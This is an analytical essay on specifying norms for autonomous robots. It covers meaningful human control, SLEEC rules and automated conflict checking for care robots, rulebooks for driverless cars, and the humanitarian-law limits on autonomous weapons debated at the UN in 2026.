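In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. This belief and desire make up her motivating reason, the consideration for which she acts. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. If the day will be dry, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. People can make this kind of mistake at any point on the proximity scale, whether about a single turn of the wheel or a whole career.

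Veluwenkamp argues that control requires tracking normative reasons. Much of the appeal of tracking comes from theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which have to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction lacks control. The addict acts on motivating reasons, since he wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy him, but he cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. If responding to one's own motives were enough for control, he would have it.

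Reason internalists hold that what a person has reason to do always depends on her motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so even on their view a robot should not track her actual ones. He accepts that this will not persuade internalists who reject the idealisation.

The distinction matters most when the person in charge is wrong. Suppose a commander mistakes a school for a barracks. A drone that tracks her motivating reasons will attack it, but one that tracks normative reasons will respond to the fact that children are inside. The distinction also complicates the earlier case of the commander who knowingly uses her weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon does not respond to the facts that count against the attack, but it can still be considered under control if the system includes the commander, who was able to respond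 to those facts and chose not to.

Whoever draws up the norms should therefore name facts wherever possible, for example "the patient is undressed" instead of "the carer wants the curtains closed". People's wishes still matter, because a patient's refusal of help is itself a fact, and often an important one.

### Do reasons belong to particular people?

Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking, as its supporters first defended it, conflicts with a popular family of moral theories. His argument has three premises:

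1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in working out who that is.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role.

It follows that the account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

He supports the first premise by dividing the worry about responsibility gaps into whether anybody suitable is responsible and whether anybody can find out who. If we defined a drone as under control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties, the definition would not help us identify whom to blame for an unjust killing.

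Veluwenkamp bases the second premise on what supporters of the account have written. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who controls it. Another group holds that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. The idea is attractive because it can connect a person to a machine's action even when she did not directly cause it.

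The third premise depends on a distinction that Thomas Nagel introduced. If my reason to visit a woman is that she is my mother, the reason is agent-relative, because it refers to me. If my reason is only that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce the same happiness has it too. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On this view, if the operator of a driverless car has a reason to want it to slow down, the designer has the same reason. We therefore cannot tell which of them controls the car from the fact that it responds to this reason.

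The argument is valid, but its second premise looks open to objection. It describes what some supporters believe about tracking, and the account already has a separate condition, tracing, for finding a responsible person.

Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. A supporter could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would mean rejecting many versions of consequentialism, which a lot of people outside philosophy also accept. She could instead say that robots should track motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but then she could no longer appeal to theories of individual responsibility, and the drone would attack the school. Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

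This last option also suits the people who write a specification. They still have to say who must do what, but they can ask which facts should change the robot's behaviour without first deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

### Sorting norms by addressee

As a practical test, a norm belongs in the specification of the robot's behaviour if the robot, once switched on, could satisfy it by itself with the sensors and moving parts it has. Otherwise the operator, the maker or a regulator has to satisfy it.

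A general norm usually has to be split into several entries. The table gives three illustrations.

| General norm | What the robot's behaviour must satisfy | What the operator must do | What the maker or regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect a patient's privacy | Keep the curtains closed while she is undressed | Update the robot's settings when her wishes change | The maker chooses sensors that reveal no more than the task requires |
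| Get help after a fall | Call for support within a set time | Answer the call and send someone | The maker gives the robot a way to detect falls and call out |
| Keep to one's side of a solid line | Cross only where a stronger norm or an exception applies | Keep the fleet's local rules up to date | The regulator decides which norms may override the line |

The choice of hardware can change the list of norms. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, note that an infrared or ultrasound motion sensor may raise few privacy concerns, while a camera doing the same job raises more. A norm can also require extra equipment. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, argue that if a care robot can tell that a patient is unwell, the duty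 of care means it should also be able to summon help. When a maker cannot provide what the norms require, the paper recommends cancelling the project and regards this as a good outcome.

It is easy to assign a norm entirely to the robot when a person must carry out part of it. For example, a robot can ask a patient whether she consents and record her answer, but a qualified person must judge whether she understood the question. If a specification lists "obtain consent" only under the robot's behaviour, it makes nobody responsible for that judgement.

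### From principles to rules

Townsend and colleagues describe a procedure for turning broad principles into rules for a particular robot. They call these SLEEC rules, for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Their example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. It has cameras, speech recognition and a screen, controls the lights and curtains, and receives health data from the person's smart watch.

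The procedure has five stages:

1. Participants identify the principles that matter in the setting. Townsend and colleagues start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice. They add others, including autonomy and privacy, from sources such as law, professional codes and religious custom.
2. They find a "proxy" for each principle, meaning something definite that can stand in for it, and match it to what the robot can do. Assent is a proxy for autonomy, for example, and speech recognition lets the robot hear it. Preliminary rules come from these matches.
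3. They examine each preliminary rule for harm it might do to other norms.
4. Where norms conflict, they judge which is more important in this setting and add an "unless" clause to the rule. Townsend and colleagues call such a clause a "defeater".
5. They label the rule by type, rate how severely it affects each principle, and return it to the third stage in case the new clause has created a new problem.

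The participants should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers. Townsend and colleagues think that consulting them makes the resulting rules legitimate, but do not claim that it guarantees agreement. Discussion may reveal deeper disagreement than anyone expected, and the participants then need a policy for proceeding without a resolution.

#### The curtain rule

The second stage produces a simple rule that serves the patient's autonomy by having the robot open the curtains when she tells it to. At the third stage, somebody notices that people outside might see her while she is getting dressed. The participants decide that privacy matters more here and add an exception. If she is undressed when she asks, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.

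The fifth stage shows that this clause has a cost. It is good for privacy, and the explanation tells the patient what is happening, but a machine is now refusing her instructions in her own home. She may become very upset. The participants rate this psychological harm as severe and add a second clause, under which the robot opens the curtains after all if she is highly distressed. The finished rule handles four situations:

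- If she is dressed and calm, the robot opens the curtains.
- If she is dressed and highly distressed, it opens them.
- If she is undressed and calm, it keeps them closed and tells her why.
- If she is undressed and highly distressed, it opens them.

The order of the clauses matters because, in the notation that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last clause whose condition is true determines the response. Swapping the two clauses would keep the curtains closed for a patient who was both undressed and distressed.

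*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reports that earlier formal versions of rules containing "unless" treated the word as "or", so that "open the curtains unless she is undressed" became "the robot opens the curtains or she is undressed". This reading becomes ambiguous when a second clause, "unless she is highly distressed", is added. Let *p* stand for "the robot opens the curtains", *q* for "she is undressed" and *r* for "she is highly distressed". The whole rule could mean "*p* or *q* or *r*", or it could mean "(*p* or *q*) and (*p* or *r*)". If she is undressed and calm, and the robot rightly keeps the curtains closed, only *q* is true, so the robot satisfies the first formula but violates the second. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* avoids the problem with a chain in which each "unless" has its own condition and response.

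#### Overridden norms and norms that have nothing to object to

When the robot opens the curtains for a distressed patient, she still has a claim to privacy, but preventing harm to her matters more. Privacy is then an overridden norm. It still applies, but another norm outweighs it, so departing from it is not a breach. Townsend and colleagues also mention a clause for night-time. If the lights are off, nobody can see in, so opening the curtains does not affect her privacy.

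They describe two kinds of defeater that fit these cases. One is a contrary reason, such as her distress. The other breaks the link between a reason and its usual conclusion, as darkness does when it makes her being undressed irrelevant to whether the curtains should be open. The difference affects what the robot should do next. After overriding her privacy, it should still protect as much of it as possible, perhaps by dimming the lights or offering her a dressing gown, but in the dark it doesn't need to, because her privacy isn't at risk.

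The finished rule includes none of these gentler measures, because a rule only covers options that somebody thought of. It also depends heavily on the words "highly distressed", and the robot has to infer distress from speech and facial expressions. If it misses her distress, it keeps the curtains closed and she stays upset, while a false detection leads it to open them and expose her to the street. Although the participants have settled the conflict between the two values, whoever sets the threshold for distress decides how often each takes priority.

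### Finding conflicts by machine

A single rule with two clauses is easy to check by hand, but when people from different professions write dozens of rules, conflicts may go unnoticed until the robot is in somebody's home. Researchers have therefore built tools that translate SLEEC rules into formal logic and search for situations in which the rules go wrong.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes if it finds the person on the floor, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for several minutes. Each rule seems sensible, but if the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off shortly afterwards, the first rule requires a call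 that the second forbids.

They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that it ends before the smoke alarm deadline. This makes the rules consistent, but during a fire the robot might still wait up to a minute to respect a refusal that had nothing to do with fire. An "unless" clause that lifts the ban as soon as the alarm sounds would better fit the reasons behind the rules. In their account of how to build the robot, the smoke alarm does take priority.

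The same rules would also stop the robot from ever calling for help for someone lying unconscious on the floor, who cannot agree to anything. Limiting the ban to responsive people who withhold their agreement fixes this fault. The robot must then check whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a reaction.

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that checks a whole set of rules for five kinds of fault:

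- A rule can never apply without causing a violation.
- A rule causes a conflict in some situations, as with the fall and the fire.
- A rule is redundant, because removing it would allow nothing new.
- The rules together rule out something the robot ought to be able to do.
- The rules together still permit something that somebody has listed as harmful.

Eight people, among them a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, wrote 233 rules with an earlier version, and the checks found 40 faults. Kolyakov and colleagues then gave four people both the earlier version and an improved one that left out irrelevant details, and all four worked faster with the second. But the test was very small, and some of the gain came from an auto-complete function.

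Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use a language model to help experts understand and resolve conflicts and redundancies that a tool has found. This may save time, but a suggested repair can include a moral choice, such as shortening the period for which a refusal counts. A person should make that choice knowingly.

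Some conflicts arise only because people change their minds. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect that no longer allows this. The software gets stuck because stopping would defeat the purpose of monitoring and continuing would violate the consent. The checker identifies the two conflicting rules, but people have to decide whether the patient's new wishes should prevail immediately or only once she is safely indoors.

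### Ranking norms with rulebooks

"Unless" clauses work well for a command that the robot either carries out or refuses. They are less suited to driving, because a car chooses among countless paths, which may satisfy each norm to different degrees. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they developed for nuTonomy's driverless cars.

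In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above it. A score of 1 for any speeding would be less useful, because a car that had to exceed the limit briefly could not improve its score by slowing down again. For collisions, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy that passes into human bodies, so that a car will at least brake when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

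The rules also have an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher rule that it violates less. When all the rules form a single ranking, the car compares its options by the highest rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. No option is ruled out, so the car can pick the least bad one even when every outcome is bad.

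#### A stopped lorry and a solid line

Suppose a lorry has stopped in a car's lane, with a solid line to one side and another car approaching in the opposite lane. The scores below are invented for illustration, and the rules are listed from highest to lowest priority.

| Rule and score | Wait behind the lorry | Squeeze past inside the lane | Cross the line now | Cross after the other car has passed |
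|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision: expected energy to human bodies, in joules | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Blockage: 1 if the car remains stuck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance: metres short of a one-metre gap | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Solid line: seconds spent across it | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra distance, in metres | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The collision rule eliminates crossing now, leaving three options. The blockage rule then eliminates waiting. Squeezing past is also ruled out because it leaves too little room beside the lorry, where someone might be climbing out of the cab. The car therefore lets the other car pass and then crosses the line. It never needs to compare the options by seconds spent across the line or metres of extra distance.

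A different ranking would change the car's choice. If the solid line ranked above clearance, the car would squeeze past inside its lane. If blockage ranked below both, it would wait. Censi and colleagues tested two rankings by running nuTonomy's planning software on a similar scene. With clearance first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to give a stationary vehicle enough room, but with lane keeping first, it stayed in the lane and passed too close.

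In the worked case, higher-ranked norms override the norm against crossing the line, but it still affects how the car crosses. If two safe crossings tied on every higher-ranked norm, the car would choose one that took four seconds over one that took nine. An "unless" clause would not create this preference for the shorter crossing unless somebody wrote it in. A manufacturer's ranking cannot create a legal exception, so if local law does not allow drivers to cross a solid line to pass a stopped lorry, the car breaks the law by crossing.

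#### What a ranking can hide

The scores involve moral judgements too. In the table, a lorry that has broken down and a lorry waiting at a red light both get a blockage score of 1, although only the broken-down lorry is a good reason to cross the line. Scoring the expected delay in minutes would distinguish the two cases.

A strict ranking also means that the smallest difference in how badly a high rule is violated outweighs any difference in the rules below it. Every manoeuvre on a real road carries some risk, so a trivial difference in expected harm could decide every case before any lower rule was applied. One remedy is to ignore violations below a threshold, as the clearance rule does once the gap reaches a metre. Another is to give two rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum, which the method allows.

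The ranking may serve somebody other than the people on the road. In another experiment by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car planned to swerve into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the vehicle at a lower speed. When the researchers made it more important to avoid collisions that would be the car's fault than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second ranking protects the car's owner or maker from liability but accepts a faster impact, which is hard to defend to the people in the vehicles.

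Censi and colleagues say that engineers should not make the important choices about safety and liability, which they want settled by national and global regulations after public debate. A rulebook can leave some rules unranked for this purpose. If a regulator ranked collision and blockage at the top but did not rank clearance against the solid line, the car could lawfully squeeze past or, when the road was clear, cross the line, and each manufacturer could choose which. Manufacturers can also add rules at the bottom, and Censi and colleagues prove that these never reverse a preference the original rulebook had fixed.

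At the time, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules and operated only in the limited range of places and conditions the company had designed them for. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### Can anyone write judgement down as rules?

Critics of this approach doubt that good judgement can take the form of ranked rules. Alan Turing wrote that nobody can produce a set of rules for what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances". The philosopher John Horty adds that nobody has stated a satisfactory moral rule with all its exceptions included, and that if one existed, it might be too long to learn or use.

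The importance of a norm can also change with the setting, which a fixed ranking does not capture. Privacy may outweigh a patient's instruction while she is getting dressed at a window that faces the street, but it hardly matters if the window overlooks an empty field. A designer can add a clause for the field and another for the hikers who sometimes cross it, but it is not obvious when the list is complete. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem with their method and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding clauses.

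Townsend and colleagues accept most of this. They deliberately leave their principles unranked and compare them only within a particular setting. They also hold that people must use judgement to decide what a principle means for a dressing robot, and may revise the principle as a result. The list of exceptions never has to be complete. Participants can stop when further work no longer increases their confidence in the rule, and start again when they learn something new. The procedure does not depend on the more optimistic view, held by some philosophers, that a finite set of principles could capture moral understanding.

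This is a good reply as far as drafting goes, since human carers also follow rules that their employers revise after something goes wrong. But when the rules do not cover a situation, a carer can think about it on the spot, whereas the robot will apply whatever rule fits. The reply is therefore more convincing for a robot that works in one flat, with people who know its rules and can change them, than for a car that may meet anything on a public road.

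A specification can reduce the problem by including a fallback for when the robot detects that no rule fits well, such as stopping somewhere safe or calling a person. The fallback does not help if the robot fails to detect the poor fit. For example, a robot that has learned only the categories "dressed" and "undressed" may classify a patient wrapped in a towel as dressed and open the curtains, which its rule permits for dressed patients.

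## Norms for military robots

International humanitarian law already contains most of the norms for armed drones. States wrote these norms for the people who plan and carry out attacks, so an engineer specifying a drone first has to sort what they demand. The drone's sensors can check some of the demands. Limits on where, when and against what the drone operates can meet others, and the rest need a person's judgement.

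The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, but states widely accept that its basic rules on attacks also bind non-members as customary law.

### Distinction

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52 of the protocol, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, but only if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

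The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because other objects are military only while an army uses them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank's shape and heat also give a sensor something to detect.

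With this limit on target types, the drone does not have to judge what people are using a vehicle or building for. However, a captured tank on display in a town square would still pass the sensor test, even though destroying it would bring no military advantage. Limiting the area where the drone operates could keep it away from the square.

People are harder to classify than objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it when they stop, so a farmer with a rifle may be a lawful target or a protected civilian guarding his goats. Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur, listed several obstacles to telling them apart, including poor sensors, a robot's inability to understand context, and the difficulty of putting legal definitions of "civilian" and "combatant" into code.

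Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. A designer can program a robot to hold fire when its confidence that a person is a combatant is below a certain level, but somebody has to choose the level. If the level is 95 per cent and the robot's confidence estimates are accurate, up to one in twenty of the people it fires at will be civilians.

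### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people in enemy hands, people who clearly show they want to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. A related rule forbids "denying quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

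Software can look for raised hands or a white flag, but people also surrender in ways that designers have not anticipated. Near Bakhmut in 2023, a Russian soldier gestured to the camera of a Ukrainian drone, and its crew understood him and guided him to their lines. An autonomous drone might not have recognized his gestures as surrender. It is even harder to recognize that someone is too wounded to fight, because a man lying motionless may be unconscious or a sniper.

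If a drone that targets people cannot recognise surrender, its users in effect deny quarter to anyone who tries to surrender to it, which violates international humanitarian law. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of such violations. It has proposed a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

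A drone that attacks only unoccupied objects, such as incoming rockets, does not need to recognize surrender. But a tank crew can climb out with their hands up, so a drone that attacks tanks needs either a test for surrender or a supervisor who can see the crew.

### Proportionality in a single strike

The proportionality rule forbids excessive harm to civilians. To see what a commander has to weigh under this rule, suppose a rocket launcher in a farmyard is firing at a bridge that the commander's troops will be crossing until 14:20. A drone overhead can destroy the launcher with a small missile.

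Three farm workers are nearby, and each has a 20 per cent chance of dying in the explosion, which makes 0.6 expected deaths. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a passing bus will be within range at the moment of impact, and if it is, each of its 20 passengers has a 30 per cent chance of dying. The bus adds 0.1 × 20 × 0.3 = 0.6, for a total of 1.2 expected deaths.

Sensors and software can help produce this estimate, but images can't show the military advantage of destroying the launcher. That advantage depends on how many troops still have to cross, whether they could wait, and whether another launcher also covers the bridge. It is much smaller once the last vehicle is across, although the launcher looks the same in the drone's images. Even a commander who knows all this has no common unit for comparing the safety of her troops with the lives of farm workers.

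She can, however, make the judgement beforehand and give the drone a limit. She might allow it to attack this launcher until 14:20, as long as expected civilian deaths stay below one. At 1.2 expected deaths, the drone has to wait. If the workers go into a stone barn and their individual risk drops to 5 per cent, the total falls to 0.75 and the drone may fire. The drone applies the limit, but the proportionality judgement is still hers. If the troops finish crossing at 14:10, the limit is based on an advantage that no longer exists, and someone has to update the drone's instructions.

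An average can also hide a small chance of many deaths. The total of 0.75 includes a one-in-ten chance of hitting a bus and killing about six people. A commander who finds that risk unacceptable can add a rule that the drone must not fire while a bus is in range, a condition that a sensor can check.

A ceiling on civilian deaths that covers a whole category of targets is much harder to defend, because it doesn't vary with what killing a particular person would achieve that day. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people as targets in Gaza. According to these reports, the military accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking member of Hamas, and operators often spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts. Lavender did not fire weapons itself, but a drone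 could apply the same kind of ceiling.

### Precautions and the review of new weapons

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

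A drone can check its target again just before it fires, but people have to choose the weapon and the time of attack before launch, and usually have to decide whether a warning would reveal too much. Limits on time and area help with all these duties, but how tight they must be depends on the operation. The ICRC's delegate pointed out in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that the draft rules set no maximum area or duration and only require that users be able to impose such limits.

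Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers and engineers can use this review, which no sensor can perform, to set limits on later operations. For example, a reviewer might approve Wood's anti-tank weapon only for use away from farmland. After an update to its image-recognition software, the weapon may confuse different objects than it did before, so the earlier test results no longer show where it is safe to use.

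The coalition Stop Killer Robots stresses that weapons reviews are a legal duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Turkey told the expert group that it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, since it has not joined the protocol. The United States requires legal reviews under its own defence policy.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building several of these norms into the weapon. His book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* describes an "ethical governor", software between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which stops the engine from running too fast.

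The governor checks each proposed attack against prohibitions from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and against obligations from the mission's orders. The robot may fire only if the attack violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The software also looks for the weapon and aiming point that would cause the least civilian harm, and blocks the attack if that harm would still be too great relative to the target's importance.

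Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In a scenario based on an incident in Afghanistan, a drone found Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor withheld fire because the rules of engagement prohibited attacks there.

The governor starts from labels such as "cemetery" and "fighter", and it cannot correct a wrong one. In *Shooting to Kill* (2016), the philosopher Seumas Miller raised a deeper objection, that computers can register physical features but not moral ones such as innocence. This matters little for a system that shoots down rockets, because a rocket's flight path shows that it is a threat, but it matters a great deal if the drone has to decide whether the farmer with the rifle is taking part in the war.

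No armed force is publicly known to have fielded the ethical governor. Arkin presented it as a proof of concept, and his laboratory later adapted the idea for a robot that would step in when relations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers became strained.

### Judging before the attack or during it

In 2025 the chair of the UN expert group asked delegations whether people could exercise judgement and control before a system selects and engages its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The group spent much of its final session, in September 2026, on this question.

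Singapore objected to an edit that would require people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. Its delegate said this seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy, and that in air defence a person would have only seconds to intervene. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement when they design the system, plan its mission and decide to activate it. Canada thought people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack.

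The ICRC agrees with part of this. Its delegate told the group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The delegate also shared New Zealand's concern that people should put compliance into practice, not just determine that an attack would be lawful. Bangladesh warned against human involvement that is "merely remote or procedural".

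Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires human judgement in attacks. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky 2025) cites Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who think autonomous weapons are unlawful because attackers have a duty to exercise discretion. The paper also cites Eric Talbot Jensen, who calls the supposed requirement of human judgement "erroneous".

The duty to cancel an attack is a good test of these positions. It applies if "it becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, and this cannot become apparent if nobody is watching. It would be perverse to let a commander escape the duty by not watching. A more sensible reading is that she must compensate beforehand by choosing the target, area and time so that the facts she relied on are unlikely to change.

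On this reading, planning is enough for a ship's defences during a missile attack, because almost nothing legally relevant can change in ten seconds. A drone that searches for hours over a populated area also needs sensors that can detect such changes, or a person who can respond to them.

### Whether machines could obey better than soldiers

Some lawyers and engineers favour autonomous weapons because they expect such weapons to break the law less often than human soldiers do. Arkin argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain of its target, and that it feels no anger or wish for revenge. He cited a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by US Army medical staff, in which fewer than half of each group agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

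Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2013 that autonomous weapons might eventually discriminate between targets more precisely than people do. Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller complain that participants in the debate play down the limitations of human soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky cite all four of these writers and even raise the possibility that machines could one day assess proportionality more accurately than people. Russia similarly claims that these weapons have advantages for humanitarian law.

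It is reasonable to compare machines with actual soldiers rather than ideal ones, but only on the same tasks under the same conditions. A low error rate against tanks in a desert shows little about how a drone will perform when looking for fighters in a city. Machine errors can also spread more widely than one soldier's panic, because every drone with the same software may make the same mistake at the same time.

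### Dignity, mercy and the freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky object to weapons whose targeting nobody can influence during an attack, even assuming for the sake of argument that machines comply with the law at least as well as people do.

They first criticise two familiar arguments from dignity. One is that "death by algorithm" degrades its victims because a machine cannot value the lives it takes. The other, from Asaro, is that justice depends on human reason and cannot be delegated to an automated process. Both arguments depend on a sharp difference between the soldier who fires and the people who programmed and launched the weapon. But the programmers are human too, and if they allow only lawful attacks, it is not clear what the soldier adds.

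A soldier might show compassion that a robot would lack. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. Heller replies that anyone who counts the soldiers who showed mercy must also count those who killed civilians on purpose.

To avoid this reply, Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice. They use an example that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous, from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to shoot, but he did not, partly because a man in that state no longer seemed to be a "Fascist" but a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky think it matters that Orwell could decide not to shoot, whether from pity, principle or a whim, and that an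 enemy can hope for such a decision.

They connect this freedom to the structure of humanitarian law, which permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. Arkin's governor therefore had to take its obligations to fire from military orders. Armies have usually attacked only some of the targets they lawfully could, but a force of autonomous weapons might attack all of them, all the time. The result could be close to total war, which would defeat the law's humanitarian purpose without breaking any of its rules.

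Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that the argument would be weaker against a weapon that sometimes held back as people do. They see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon.

The second concession is a large one, because a commander can program a drone to use less force than the law permits. She can tell it to attack only advancing tanks, for example, and no more than five of them. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that such restraint would be scripted in advance, so nobody could have a change of heart. But the same is largely true of artillery. A gunner who fires at coordinates twenty kilometres away cannot see an enemy soldier holding up his trousers and decide to spare him. Both the gunner and the person who launches the drone can refuse to attack.

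Their argument is strongest when a person would otherwise have seen the target, as the crew of a remotely operated drone does. Replacing that crew removes a real opportunity for mercy. A specification can preserve some of that opportunity by letting a supervisor call off a lawful attack without giving a reason. The specification should also not count every lawful target the drone left alone as a failure.

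The argument's legal basis is less secure. Shany and Shereshevsky find no rule in humanitarian law that explicitly requires meaningful human control. They appeal instead to the principle of humanity and to the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity" where specific rules are missing. They find more support in human rights law. They also admit that states may ignore duties that lawyers derive from general principles, as they did when the ICRC tried to derive a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets.

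### United States policy

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that select their own targets, but senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before fielding, except for uses such as defending bases and ships against sudden attacks. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator.

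The Lieber Institute reports that the directive still guided American diplomats in 2026. In March they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argue that no single threshold suits every weapon, because a system that defends against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. They also argue that existing law requires judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards would put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them.

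The drawback of this flexibility is that "good faith" describes the operator's honesty, and an honest operator with 20 seconds for each target may still know almost nothing about it. The same wording affects companies that supply the armed forces. In a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's AI. Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to the human control that existing policy requires.

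### The elements of September 2026

The final report of the UN expert group contains "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The consensus on these elements included 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The elements are not a treaty and are not legally binding.

Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week, the chair proposed "control and human judgment", and he used this phrase when he presented the adopted elements. Israel had asked for the change because some readers might take "human judgment and control" to mean that a person must control the system continuously. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom supported the change, answering that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. In the new word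 order, "human" clearly describes the judgement, but a software limit might count as control.

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair explained that the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specify how people exercise both. The elements also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects. Other measures concern responsibility and accountability.

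The definition of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, and the group rejected proposals to define them by purpose or main function. According to the United Nations record of the last day, the chair explained an exception. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people responsible for the attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but inside it if they specify only a category and the weapon decides which objects to attack. A drone that a crew sends against a column of tanks they have identified would therefore be outside the definition, while one that looks for any tank along a road would be inside.

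Reactions to the final text were mixed. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down", and according to an article from the Lieber Institute, it does little more than repeat existing law. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and that the word "must" only reflects duties each state already has.

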